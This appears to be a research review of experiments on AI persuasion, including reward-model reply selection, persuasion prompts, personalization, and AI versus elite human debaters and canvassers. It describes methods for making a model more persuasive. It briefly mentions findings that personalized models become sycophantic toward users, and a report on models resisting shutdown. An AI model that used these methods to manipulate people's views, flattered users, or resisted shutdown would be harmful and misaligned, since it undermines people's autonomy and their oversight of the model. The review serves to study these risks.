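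A cleaner comparison in the same data holds the pre-trained model constant. Qwen1.5-72B moved opinion by 6.3 pp with the researchers' own ordinary dialogue training and by 8.7 pp in the version its developer had post-trained. The developer's version was level with the researchers' version of Llama3-405B, which took 28 times the computation.

Neither company is known to have aimed for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two post-training methods designed for it, and the more successful one used a reward model, which predicts which of several drafts will persuade best without testing them on people. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict where a person's opinion would end up. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

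With this method the effect of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.9 to 9.0 pp. It was then more persuasive than the 405-billion-parameter Llama without selection (7.6 pp) and about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the system they tested was not really small, since a version of GPT-4o chose every reply, and training it took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. They did not test whether a small reward model would choose replies equally well.

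Selection helped the commercial models much less, perhaps because their replies are more alike. The researchers think their method could do better, because it only chose among replies written under the same prompt.

Their other method was supervised fine-tuning, which trained a model to imitate 9,270 conversations after which people had changed their minds more than expected. The gain was 0.26 pp, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.69. It may have been small because some people are much easier to persuade than others. A conversation that ends with a big change of opinion may have been with one of those people, and in that case a model gains little by copying it.

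Dalmiere and colleagues had more success with supervised fine-tuning in October 2026, though much of the gain may be because their model started low after earlier training on conspiracy websites. In the *levers* study, a closely related Llama model that began with ordinary dialogue training improved only from 5.9 to 6.7 pp, and the two intervals overlap.

Dalmiere and colleagues then added a stage of preference optimization, which uses pairs of arguments for the same claim to train the model to favour the one that moved readers further. The extra gain was a negligible 0.03 standard deviations, but with about 175 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of up to 0.25 standard deviations. The pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the fine-tuning, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

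This evidence is weaker than the *levers* study's. Dalmiere and colleagues used fixed texts, not conversations, and did not preregister the experiment. They also report a supplementary analysis in which the model with preference training was much less persuasive than the model without it among people with typical starting opinions. That is hard to reconcile with the two models' almost identical average effects.

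### Prompts

The easiest way to make a model more persuasive may be to tell it how to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven more specific strategies. The most effective was the information prompt, an instruction to give facts and evidence, especially ones the person was unlikely to know. It moved opinion by 2.3 pp more than the plain instruction and produced the largest number of fact-checkable claims. A debating style added 1.3 pp, and a prompt that let the model mix strategies added 1.4 pp. Telling stories and describing what other people think made no difference on average.

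Two well-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction. Appealing to the person's moral values did 0.8 pp worse, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before making a case, did 1.5 pp worse. The motivational interview in Argyle's experiments, which also relied on questions, was weak too. In a chat of about seven turns, a model that spends the first few listening has less time to argue. The techniques may still work when people use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a chatbot may seem less empathetic than a human canvasser, which would hurt these approaches most.

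### Where the 51% and 27% come from

The abstract of the *levers* study puts the gains from post-training and prompting at "as much as 51% and 27%", but the two figures are different kinds of measurement.

The 27% is an average over all the models and experiments. Conversations with the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction.

The paper does not say which comparison produced the 51%, but it matches the gain from reply selection for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.93 to 8.97 pp. That is the largest gain for any single model, and the percentage is high partly because the model started from a low base. In commercial models, the same method added 0.63 pp to an average effect of 9.8 pp, or about 6%, so reply selection is unlikely to make a leading commercial model 50% more persuasive. The larger gain among commercial models came from whatever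 changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, which raised the effect by about 36%.

### All the levers at once

A campaign could combine these methods. To estimate their combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to predict how persuasive each combination of model, post-training, prompt and personalization they had tested would be. They then examined what happened in the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. Each prediction came from data that excluded that conversation, so the method did not simply select the people whose views happened to change most.

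Those 500 conversations moved opinion by 15.9 pp on average, compared with 9.4 pp for all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2 pp. Opponents have more room to move, since someone who starts at 90 can rise by only ten points. With just 500 conversations, the margin of error around 15.9 is probably more than a point in either direction. The gain also came with lower accuracy.

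Reaching that figure probably did not require a very large model. With reply selection, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an average effect of 12.7 pp across the eight prompts. In the same experiment, the information prompt did about 3 pp better than the average prompt. Adding the two gives about 15.7 pp, without using the largest models in the study. This is above the 12 pp ceiling that the single-message researchers suggested, though they proposed it only for messages like the ones they tested.

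### Newer commercial models

The newest models in the *levers* study date from early 2025. Chen and colleagues tested seven later models from four developers in a comparison published in March 2026. They ran two experiments, in August and November 2025, with 19,145 people in total, on the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured effects as changes in the share of people who take a side, so the results cannot be compared with the *levers* figures.

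Anthropic's Claude models came first overall in both experiments. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion on the minimum wage by 16.7 pp, compared with 14.5 pp for GPT-5, 13.6 pp for Gemini 3 and 10.7 pp for Grok 4. Each figure has a standard error of 1.4 pp, so the gap between Claude and Grok is very unlikely to be chance, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could easily be equal. Chen and colleagues ranked the models by developer and had no measure of their size, so their results can't improve the estimate of the slope. The results do confirm that leading models from different companies can differ by several points.

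They conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their reason is that these models beat human campaign advertisements, while Claude 3.5 only matched them in the team's earlier work. This is plausible, but neither of the new experiments included an older model, so the conclusion rests on a comparison between studies with different participants. The improvement could also reflect better post-training as easily as greater size.

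Chen and colleagues' most surprising result was that the information prompt, which they copied exactly from the *levers* study, gave no reliable advantage over a plain instruction to persuade when averaged over all the models. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 pp in August and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0 pp in November. They report that it helped Claude and Grok, but in the larger August experiment those gains were below 1 pp and within the margin of error, so the harm to the GPT models is better established than the benefit to the others.

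To look for a reason, the team had GPT-5.2 rate the November conversations for ten persuasion strategies. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 made calls to action unusually often, such as suggesting that the person contact a state representative. Conversations with more of these calls ended in larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers showed no such link. Chen and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as cause and effect, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has already been persuaded.

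A simpler possibility is that developers' post-training had already taught the newer GPT models to argue well, and that a detailed script interfered. Whatever the cause, the prompt that had made GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 most persuasive nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect, so a campaign could not assume that the best combination from the *levers* study would still work on later models.

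## How much does tailoring the argument to the person add?

In the largest political experiments, personalization adds less than half a percentage point. Some smaller studies report much bigger gains, but most of their headline results don't compare a personalized AI with the same AI without personal information.

People worried about tailored persuasion before chatbots existed. In 2016, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to aim political advertisements at particular voters, a practice known as microtargeting. At the time, campaigns still needed people to write each version of an advertisement. A language model can write a different argument for every voter at almost no cost, so even a modest gain from tailoring would be worth having.

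### What the 81% figure compares

The best-known evidence for a large gain from tailoring is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans debated online for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. Each person rated a proposition from 1 to 5, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, then argued for a randomly chosen side and rated it again. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

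People who debated GPT-4 when it had information about them had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view (95% interval 26 to 161%) than people who debated a human without such information. The 81.2% therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of telling GPT-4 about the person.

The experiment also tested GPT-4 without personal information, which helps separate the effect of personalization from that of the model. Its odds were 21.9% higher than those of the human opponents, a difference that could easily be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the information raised the odds by about 49%. Salvi and colleagues report a P-value of 0.04 for this comparison, which implies an interval from roughly 2% to 117%. Personalization probably helped, but 150 debates in each AI condition are too few to distinguish a trivial gain from a very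 large one.

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the information. Its personalized and generic arguments were very similar in length, tone and analytical language. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it chose different points to raise, but they did not establish this. Human opponents given the same information did no better with it, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to read it and write their arguments.

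The 81.2% figure still causes confusion. In October 2026 Dalmiere and colleagues cited it as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data", and as evidence of a consensus that personalization is decisive. The wording is literally true, but it leaves out that the other persuader was human. Their experiment can't show whether personalization is decisive, because they personalized every AI-written persuasive text in the same way.

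### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total. Most compared messages that suited a person's psychology with messages written for someone different. ChatGPT wrote one iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", and the more extraverted people were, the more they favoured the first. This shows that ChatGPT can write for a personality type, but not that tailoring beats ordinary advertising, because an advertiser who knew nothing about its customers would send them all a generic message, not one written for the wrong personality.

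The difference matters because a badly matched message can do worse than a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested all three kinds on 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four issues. It wrote some without personal information, some using up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion, occupation and party, and some using false facts. The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were:

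| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Correctly tailored messages were on average 1.7 pp more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones but 1.4 pp less persuasive than generic ones. If the experiment had not included generic messages, personalization would have appeared to help. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the implied 95% interval for the comparison with generic messages runs from a loss of 3.6 pp to a gain of 0.9 pp. The pattern was similar in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, the study of charity appeals. Wrongly personalized appeals consistently raised the least, and correctly personalized ones raised more than generic ones in only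 one of the two experiments.

On China and NATO, correct tailoring made GPT-4 significantly less persuasive. A skilled persuader could have ignored the information about the reader and done no worse, so GPT-4 probably used it badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest it may be wrong about what particular groups believe, or treat everyone in a group as holding its most common opinion. A message for "a Democrat" could then seem like a stereotype to many Democrats. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not reliably help either. Each extra fact added 0.13 pp, which was within the margin of error.

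Matz and colleagues compared personalized with generic advertisements in their final experiment. They already knew the personalities of the 297 participants from earlier studies, so they could have ChatGPT write for each person's most distinctive trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who first saw a personalized advertisement were willing to pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, on a scale up to $2,000. For Nike trainers, the difference was $5 and not statistically significant. Matz and colleagues suggest that an advertisement for a trip has more that can be adapted, since one person may want museums and another nightlife.

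These outcomes are ratings and stated willingness to pay, not changes of opinion. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) similarly found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality, though the effects were small. Such ratings can be misleading. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy, but did not consistently affect how much they gave to charity.

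The two research groups disagree less than their headlines suggest. Teeny and Matz warned against treating the null result as proof that AI can't improve personalized persuasion, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They noted that they had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and that their result might be a lower bound. Kellogg Insight's article on Teeny and Matz's work, *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, still describes better results from individualized messages as the common theme of the research. It also notes that some studies target demographics and others personality or morals.

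### Political experiments with a generic comparison

Argyle and colleagues also compared tailored and generic messages directly. For the tailored ones, GPT-4 received the reader's answers on about a dozen subjects, including income, religion, marital status and ideology. The tailored messages were about as persuasive as the generic ones, although the experiments could have missed a small gain. Both kinds of message made much the same main arguments, so GPT-4 seems to have changed mainly how it presented them.

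The *levers* study was large enough to measure a much smaller gain. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with and without personal information, using three methods:

- They added the person's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on earlier conversations together with that information and nine demographic and political facts about each person.
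- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose among draft replies.

Across all methods and experiments, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (pp) (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), a gain of about 5% over the average effect of 8.5 pp without it. The separate estimates ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 pp, but the interval around the highest reaches 1.8 pp, so one of the methods could be somewhat better than the average suggests. The gain was about 0.7 pp in conversations where a reward model chose the replies, compared with 0.4 pp in the rest, a difference well within the margin of error.

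This is the best available estimate for political conversation. It is compatible with the lower end of what Salvi and colleagues found and doesn't contradict the result for weekends in Rome. People may differ more in what they want from a holiday than in which argument about housing policy they find convincing.

### Why the gain depends on how differently people respond

Tailoring can only help if different people respond best to different messages. If one argument works best on everyone, a campaign should send everyone that argument, no matter how much it knows about them.

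Suppose a campaign has two messages, and each moves opinion by 8 pp on average. Each message's effect varies from person to person around that average, following a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The two effects are independent, so a person's response to one message doesn't help predict their response to the other. Sending everyone the same message gains 8 pp, while a campaign that knows which message will work better on each person gets the larger of the two effects every time.

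The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Here the average of the two effects is still 8 pp across the population, so the benefit of tailoring is half the average gap. The gap has a standard deviation of *s*√2. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average distance from zero is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, which makes the average gap 2*s*/√π. Half of that is the gain:

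*gain from perfect knowledge = s ÷ √π ≈ 0.56 × s*

If *s* is 1 pp, perfect knowledge of every voter adds only about 0.6 pp. If *s* is 5 pp, it adds 2.8 pp.

Real campaigns have to guess which message will work better on each person, which reduces the gain. If their predictions of the gap correlate with the true gap at *r*, the gain is multiplied by *r*. With *s* at 5 pp, a correlation of 0.3 reduces it from 2.8 to about 0.85 pp. The gain is also smaller if one message is better on average. When *s* is 1 pp and the average difference is 2 pp, perfect knowledge adds only 0.05 pp to sending everyone the better message, because the other one works better on few people.

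Having more messages to choose from raises the gain. With ten equally good, independent messages and *s* at 5 pp, perfect knowledge adds 7.7 pp. A language model can write far more than ten, but many of them will make similar points, and people who like one will tend to like the others. Differences in how persuadable people are in general don't increase the gain, because if someone moves 15 pp whichever message they read, the campaign has no reason to choose one over another.

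Hackenburg and colleagues take their small gain as support for theories in which people respond to messages in much the same way, but it could also come from poor predictions. In the two-message example, a gain of 0.43 pp could mean that *s* is about 0.8 pp and the persuader predicts everyone's responses perfectly, or that *s* is 5 pp and its predictions correlate with the truth at only 0.15. In the second case, a model that understood people better could gain several times as much. Since GPT-4 apparently handled personal information badly in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, poor prediction deserves some weight as an explanation.

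Researchers cannot measure *s* directly, because someone who has read one message about an issue cannot read a second as if they had never seen the first. They can compare groups instead, and groups usually respond alike. Argyle and colleagues found little sign that different approaches worked best for conservatives, liberals and people with neutral views. But comparing groups would miss any large differences between people of the same age and party.

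Tappin and others avoided the problem of poor predictions by testing messages on people first, then using machine learning to choose the message most likely to persuade each kind of person. Hackenburg and Margetts describe this as the most extensive evaluation of microtargeting at the time, and report that it found a significant advantage, but only on some issues. Campaigns may therefore gain more from testing which messages persuade which people than from relying on a language model's predictions.

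### Adapting during the conversation

A chatbot can learn about someone without having a profile of them. Suppose a woman opposes a charge for driving into the city centre because she takes her father to hospital there every week. Her age, education and party would not reveal this, but she might well mention it in her first reply. The chatbot could then tell her about exemptions for patients.

In the *levers* study, the models without personal information could still read and answer everything the person wrote. The 0.43 pp is therefore the gain from knowing something about the person in advance, not the whole benefit of adapting to them. It may have been so small partly because the prompts contained the person's rating and reasons, which many people would have given in the conversation anyway.

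None of these experiments measures how much adapting to replies adds by itself. Conversations in the *levers* study persuaded people more than single messages did, but they also contained more material. A cleaner test would compare two chatbots that wrote the same amount over the same number of turns, only one of which could see the person's replies. If the chatbot that couldn't see them did almost as well, most of the advantage of conversation would come from the extra arguments.

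### Long-term memory

Commercial chatbots can now remember earlier conversations, which could reveal far more about a person than a short survey. Several months of conversations might show whom someone trusts, what they worry about and which arguments have changed their mind before. This extra information would raise *r* in the two-message example. As of December 2026, however, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot with this kind of memory changes political opinions more than one without it.

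*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large study, but it measured outcomes other than persuasion. It randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots, with which they discussed relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile from a long survey, and the third started afresh each day. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalization did. But personalization affected how people sought advice and shared information about themselves.

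Those findings matter for persuasion only indirectly. A person who confides more in a chatbot gives it more information to tailor its arguments with, and may trust its advice more. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Kirk and others, in which people found a chatbot with access to past conversations no more likeable or engaging, but were more inclined to see it as a friend than as a tool. Five days is also a short time for a relationship to develop.

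Memory might even make a chatbot less likely to challenge its user. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that, in a two-week study of 38 people, personalization was found to make models more likely to agree with users and mirror their views in some cases. Such a chatbot might strengthen opinions people already hold, but it would be poorly suited to changing them unless instructed to do so.

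Developers are already designing memory specifically for persuasion. *MERIT* (2026) presents a system for selling insurance that records a customer's history, the concessions made in negotiation, and how well logical, emotional and credibility-based appeals have worked on that customer. The system learns from this record without retraining the underlying model. But the customers are artificial personas, and GPT-5 judges which of three replies is the most persuasive, so it is unknown whether the method would work on real people.

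## Do AI systems persuade better than the best human persuaders?

In typed conversation, AI systems have out-persuaded every group of skilled people that researchers have tested against them, although most of the persuasive effect fades within months. Earlier evidence, much of it from older models and single messages, suggested that AI systems and humans were about equally persuasive.

### The evidence up to 2025

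*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) pooled experiments that compared AI with human persuaders directly. Seven of the 112 papers screened met the criteria, giving 12 comparisons with 17,422 participants. The effect measure was Hedges' *g*, the AI's average minus the humans' average, divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. The pooled estimate was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 0 to 100 scale, that is an AI advantage of 0.6 pp, with an interval from 1.4 pp in the humans' favour to 2.8 pp in the AI's.

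The average difference between AI and human persuaders was near zero, but AI probably did better in some settings and worse in others, since chance doesn't explain about three-quarters of the variation between the 12 results. When the team analysed the model, format and subject together, AI's performance relative to humans was about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. They advise caution about this result because they fitted five coefficients to only 12 data points.

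The bigger problem now is that the evidence is old. The search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. Seven of the 12 comparisons also used single messages, so the pooled average is weak evidence of how a current model would do against a skilled person in live conversation.

### The contest with expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. Three experiments measured opinions and the fourth measured donations to charity. The team released the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

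In the opinion experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy. Software then randomly connected them to an AI or a logged-in human persuader, without telling them which. They took turns typing, and participants could leave after two turns. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all given the information prompt that had worked best in the *levers* study. That prompt greatly reduced GPT-5's persuasive effect when Chen and colleagues tried it, so it may have made GPT-5.4 less persuasive here too.

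The weakest human group was a sample of ordinary online workers, who earned a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth. To find better amateur persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament over three weeks, with 1,154 people competing in 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI.

The third group was 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions they could argue best, and the other groups had to use the same ones. The researchers also paid them to research the issues for about eight hours each, and gave them practice conversations with real participants.

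The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance, but had no practice sessions.

All the groups except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their persuasive effect relative to the AI's. A debater who matched the AI would have earned £15 per conversation, and the average was about £8.50.

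| Persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI moved opinion by about 13 percentage points, nearly three times as much as the ordinary workers and about one and a half times as much as the debaters. It led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the human groups.

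Perhaps the most surprising result is that the canvassers, despite their experience, did about as well as amateurs who had won an online tournament. Skill at persuading strangers in person may transfer poorly to typed arguments about policy, or the tournament winners may have benefited from about 13 practice conversations on the same platform. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either would mean that the canvassers' score understates how persuasive they are in their normal work.

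### Coaching against the AI

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its prompt. They could also reread their own conversations, marked with how far each person's opinion had moved, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

With coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

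Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 pp. The 6.0 pp figure compares the debaters only with the AI conversations in their own experiment, while the 4.6 pp in the table compares them with the AI's average across all three experiments. The lead fell by 1.9 pp, nearly twice the debaters' own improvement, so part of the fall probably came from the AI performing slightly worse in the second experiment.

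They conclude that training people "does not appear to close that gap". That is true of the training they gave, but eight hours is a short time to learn from a stronger opponent. They themselves note that people have become better at board games by studying AI that can beat them. The debaters did tie with the AI when it had to write as slowly and as briefly as they did.

### Could any individual match the AI?

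A group average can hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, since each coached debater has one from before coaching and one from after. None exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 percentage points in those experiments. The highest was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater.

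The result is less decisive because each human persuader held few conversations. The debaters averaged about 18 in the first experiment. If people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 18 points after adjusting for their first ratings, the standard error for a debater with 18 conversations is 18 ÷ √18, or about 4.2 pp, which is almost as large as the gap between the debaters and the AI.

To deal with this noise, Hackenburg and colleagues used a method that pulls each person's estimate towards the average for their group. It pulls harder when the members of a group seem to differ less. Across the groups, persuaders differed from their group's average by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 pp, so nobody's estimate could be far from that average. A debater who really was as good as the AI might well have received an estimate several points too low.

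The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates then exceeded the AI's average by a statistically significant margin. Chance would have produced about 16 if every persuader had been as good as the AI. There is therefore no good evidence that anyone was better, although the data cannot rule out that one or two people were.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that a new persuader from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding the AI. The highest estimate, 0.09%, is for the tournament winners. The calculation assumes that ability within each group follows a bell curve, which is hardest to check at the extremes, where exceptional persuaders would be.

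The contest shows that people who are better than the AI at this task are rare, but it doesn't rule them out. If the top tenth of British adults, about 5 million people, are as persuasive as the tournament winners, then 0.09% of them, or about 4,500, would be better than the AI.

### Donations to Save the Children

Changing people's behaviour may require different skills from changing their attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated and information-heavy conversations did less to prompt political action. They therefore ran a fourth experiment with real money.

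They chose a cause that suited the human canvassers, whose firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of the firm's canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was prompted to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Conversations typically lasted ten minutes. Afterwards, each potential donor could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity, so an effect of 1 percentage point equals a penny per person.

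Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Most of this difference came from larger gifts, as donors gave 12.9 pence more with the AI than with the canvassers. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI.

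Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That is correct for the central estimates, but the ratio is much less well established than the AI's lead of 14.7 pence, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. With the same lead, the AI would be a little over twice as effective if the canvassers' effect was 11.6 pence, and more than ten times as effective if it was 1.5 pence.

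The stakes were very low. People were deciding what to do with a pound that the researchers had just given them, while AppcoUK's donors had given an average of £36.50 each. Someone may give away 20 pence of a small windfall and still refuse to enter their bank details. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, but a charity couldn't use it to estimate how many regular donors an AI would recruit.

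### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments re-rated the positions they had discussed. This was between five and ten months after their conversations, with a median of ten months. The table gives the effects for these people only, so its first column differs slightly from the results above.

| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | At follow-up (95% interval) |
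|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4) |

By the follow-up, the AI had lost about 85% of its effect, and the humans' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead, but its margin was only about a quarter of the original. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, so it is slightly weaker evidence than the main results, though they analysed it with the same statistical models.

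They argue that careless answering or a wish to please the researchers cannot easily explain an effect that lasts this long. This is convincing for the 1.9 pp that lasted. The follow-up cannot show whether the other 11 pp were real changes of mind that wore off or partly politeness towards a partner who had just spent a quarter of an hour making a case.

The AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect over time as the humans did. This counts against the suspicion that its long, rapid messages may have overwhelmed people, leaving them little chance to think of objections. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt with little thought tend to fade sooner, so in that case the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'.

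People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated. The difference between the two was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0 pence, well below the original difference of 14.7 pence.

How much this fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A charity keeps a donation even if the effect on the donor later fades, but a campaign that wins someone over ten months before an election has gained very little unless it talks to them again. No one has yet tested whether repeated conversations with AIs this persuasive would sustain the effect.

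### What the contest left out

Everyone in these experiments typed, though canvassers and debaters usually speak. They might do better in speech, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that the gain could be small. Political messages persuade only slightly better on video than in text, and adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Neither result comes from a comparison with AI, so it is still unclear how much speaking would help human persuaders against AI.

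The chat software also held the human persuaders back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Debaters who had done many hours of research had to type out every argument from scratch, while in a real campaign they could have pasted in prepared passages. Since the AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed, the ban on pasting may have put the humans at a considerable disadvantage. A next experiment could give the debaters a file of their best paragraphs.

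All the conversations were between strangers. Much persuasion happens between people who know each other, as when a doctor messages a patient or a friend suggests voting. A text from someone familiar can be unusually effective, so an AI that beats a champion debater might still be less persuasive than a friend or relative. The contest also included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, any of whom might have done better than the canvassers.

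The people being persuaded were paid volunteers, and many took part several times. The AI also led in their first sessions, so practice with the format does not explain its lead. The lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, including ones defined by demographics, politics and psychology. But all of these volunteers had agreed to a long political conversation, and people who would refuse one may respond differently.

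These limits cast more doubt on how large and how general the AI's advantage is than on whether it exists. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human side money, time and a choice of topics, and the AI won by several points each time. For typed conversation between strangers, the result is about as secure as one research team can make it. Independent replication would now add more than another experiment of the same design by the same group.

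### Which bar for "superhuman" does this clear?

The AI is far more persuasive than the average person, and it also beats professionals at typed persuasion about policy. It is less certain whether it beats them at their own jobs. The donation experiment comes closest to testing this, because the canvassers were raising money for a charity their firm knew well. However, they were still typing, and the people they wrote to had a spare pound to give.

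The evidence that AI meets the stricter standard, outperforming every human, is strong but incomplete. The AI was more persuasive on average than any group, and no individual was demonstrably better. But the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters and 19 canvassers, not the most persuasive people alive, and measured each person's persuasiveness imprecisely. It is reasonable to call AI superhuman at typed political persuasion between strangers, compared with everyone tested so far.

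AI systems are still far from meeting the highest standard, which is persuading almost anyone of almost anything. After a conversation with the AI, 52% of initial opponents still did not support the position, even though opinions on these policy questions change fairly easily.

### Persuasion in developers' risk frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both describe their approach to this risk as exploratory. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. This framework sets levels of danger for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks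 it may address better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the reasons given in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) concern hacking, not persuasion. Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), developed tests that include human participants. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold at which a model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and would probably cause severe harm. In April 2026 Google also introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation. A model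 could therefore beat every debater in the contest without reaching Google's threshold, because neither a shift in policy opinions nor a donation of 20 pence amounts to severe harm.

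## Why do AI systems persuade better than people in conversation?

The leading explanation is that an AI system writes far more than a person does in the same conversation, and so makes many more factual claims. When researchers slowed an AI down and shortened its messages, it lost its lead over coached debaters, which is good evidence that volume matters. It is less certain that people are persuaded by the number of claims rather than by something else that comes with long, fast messages.

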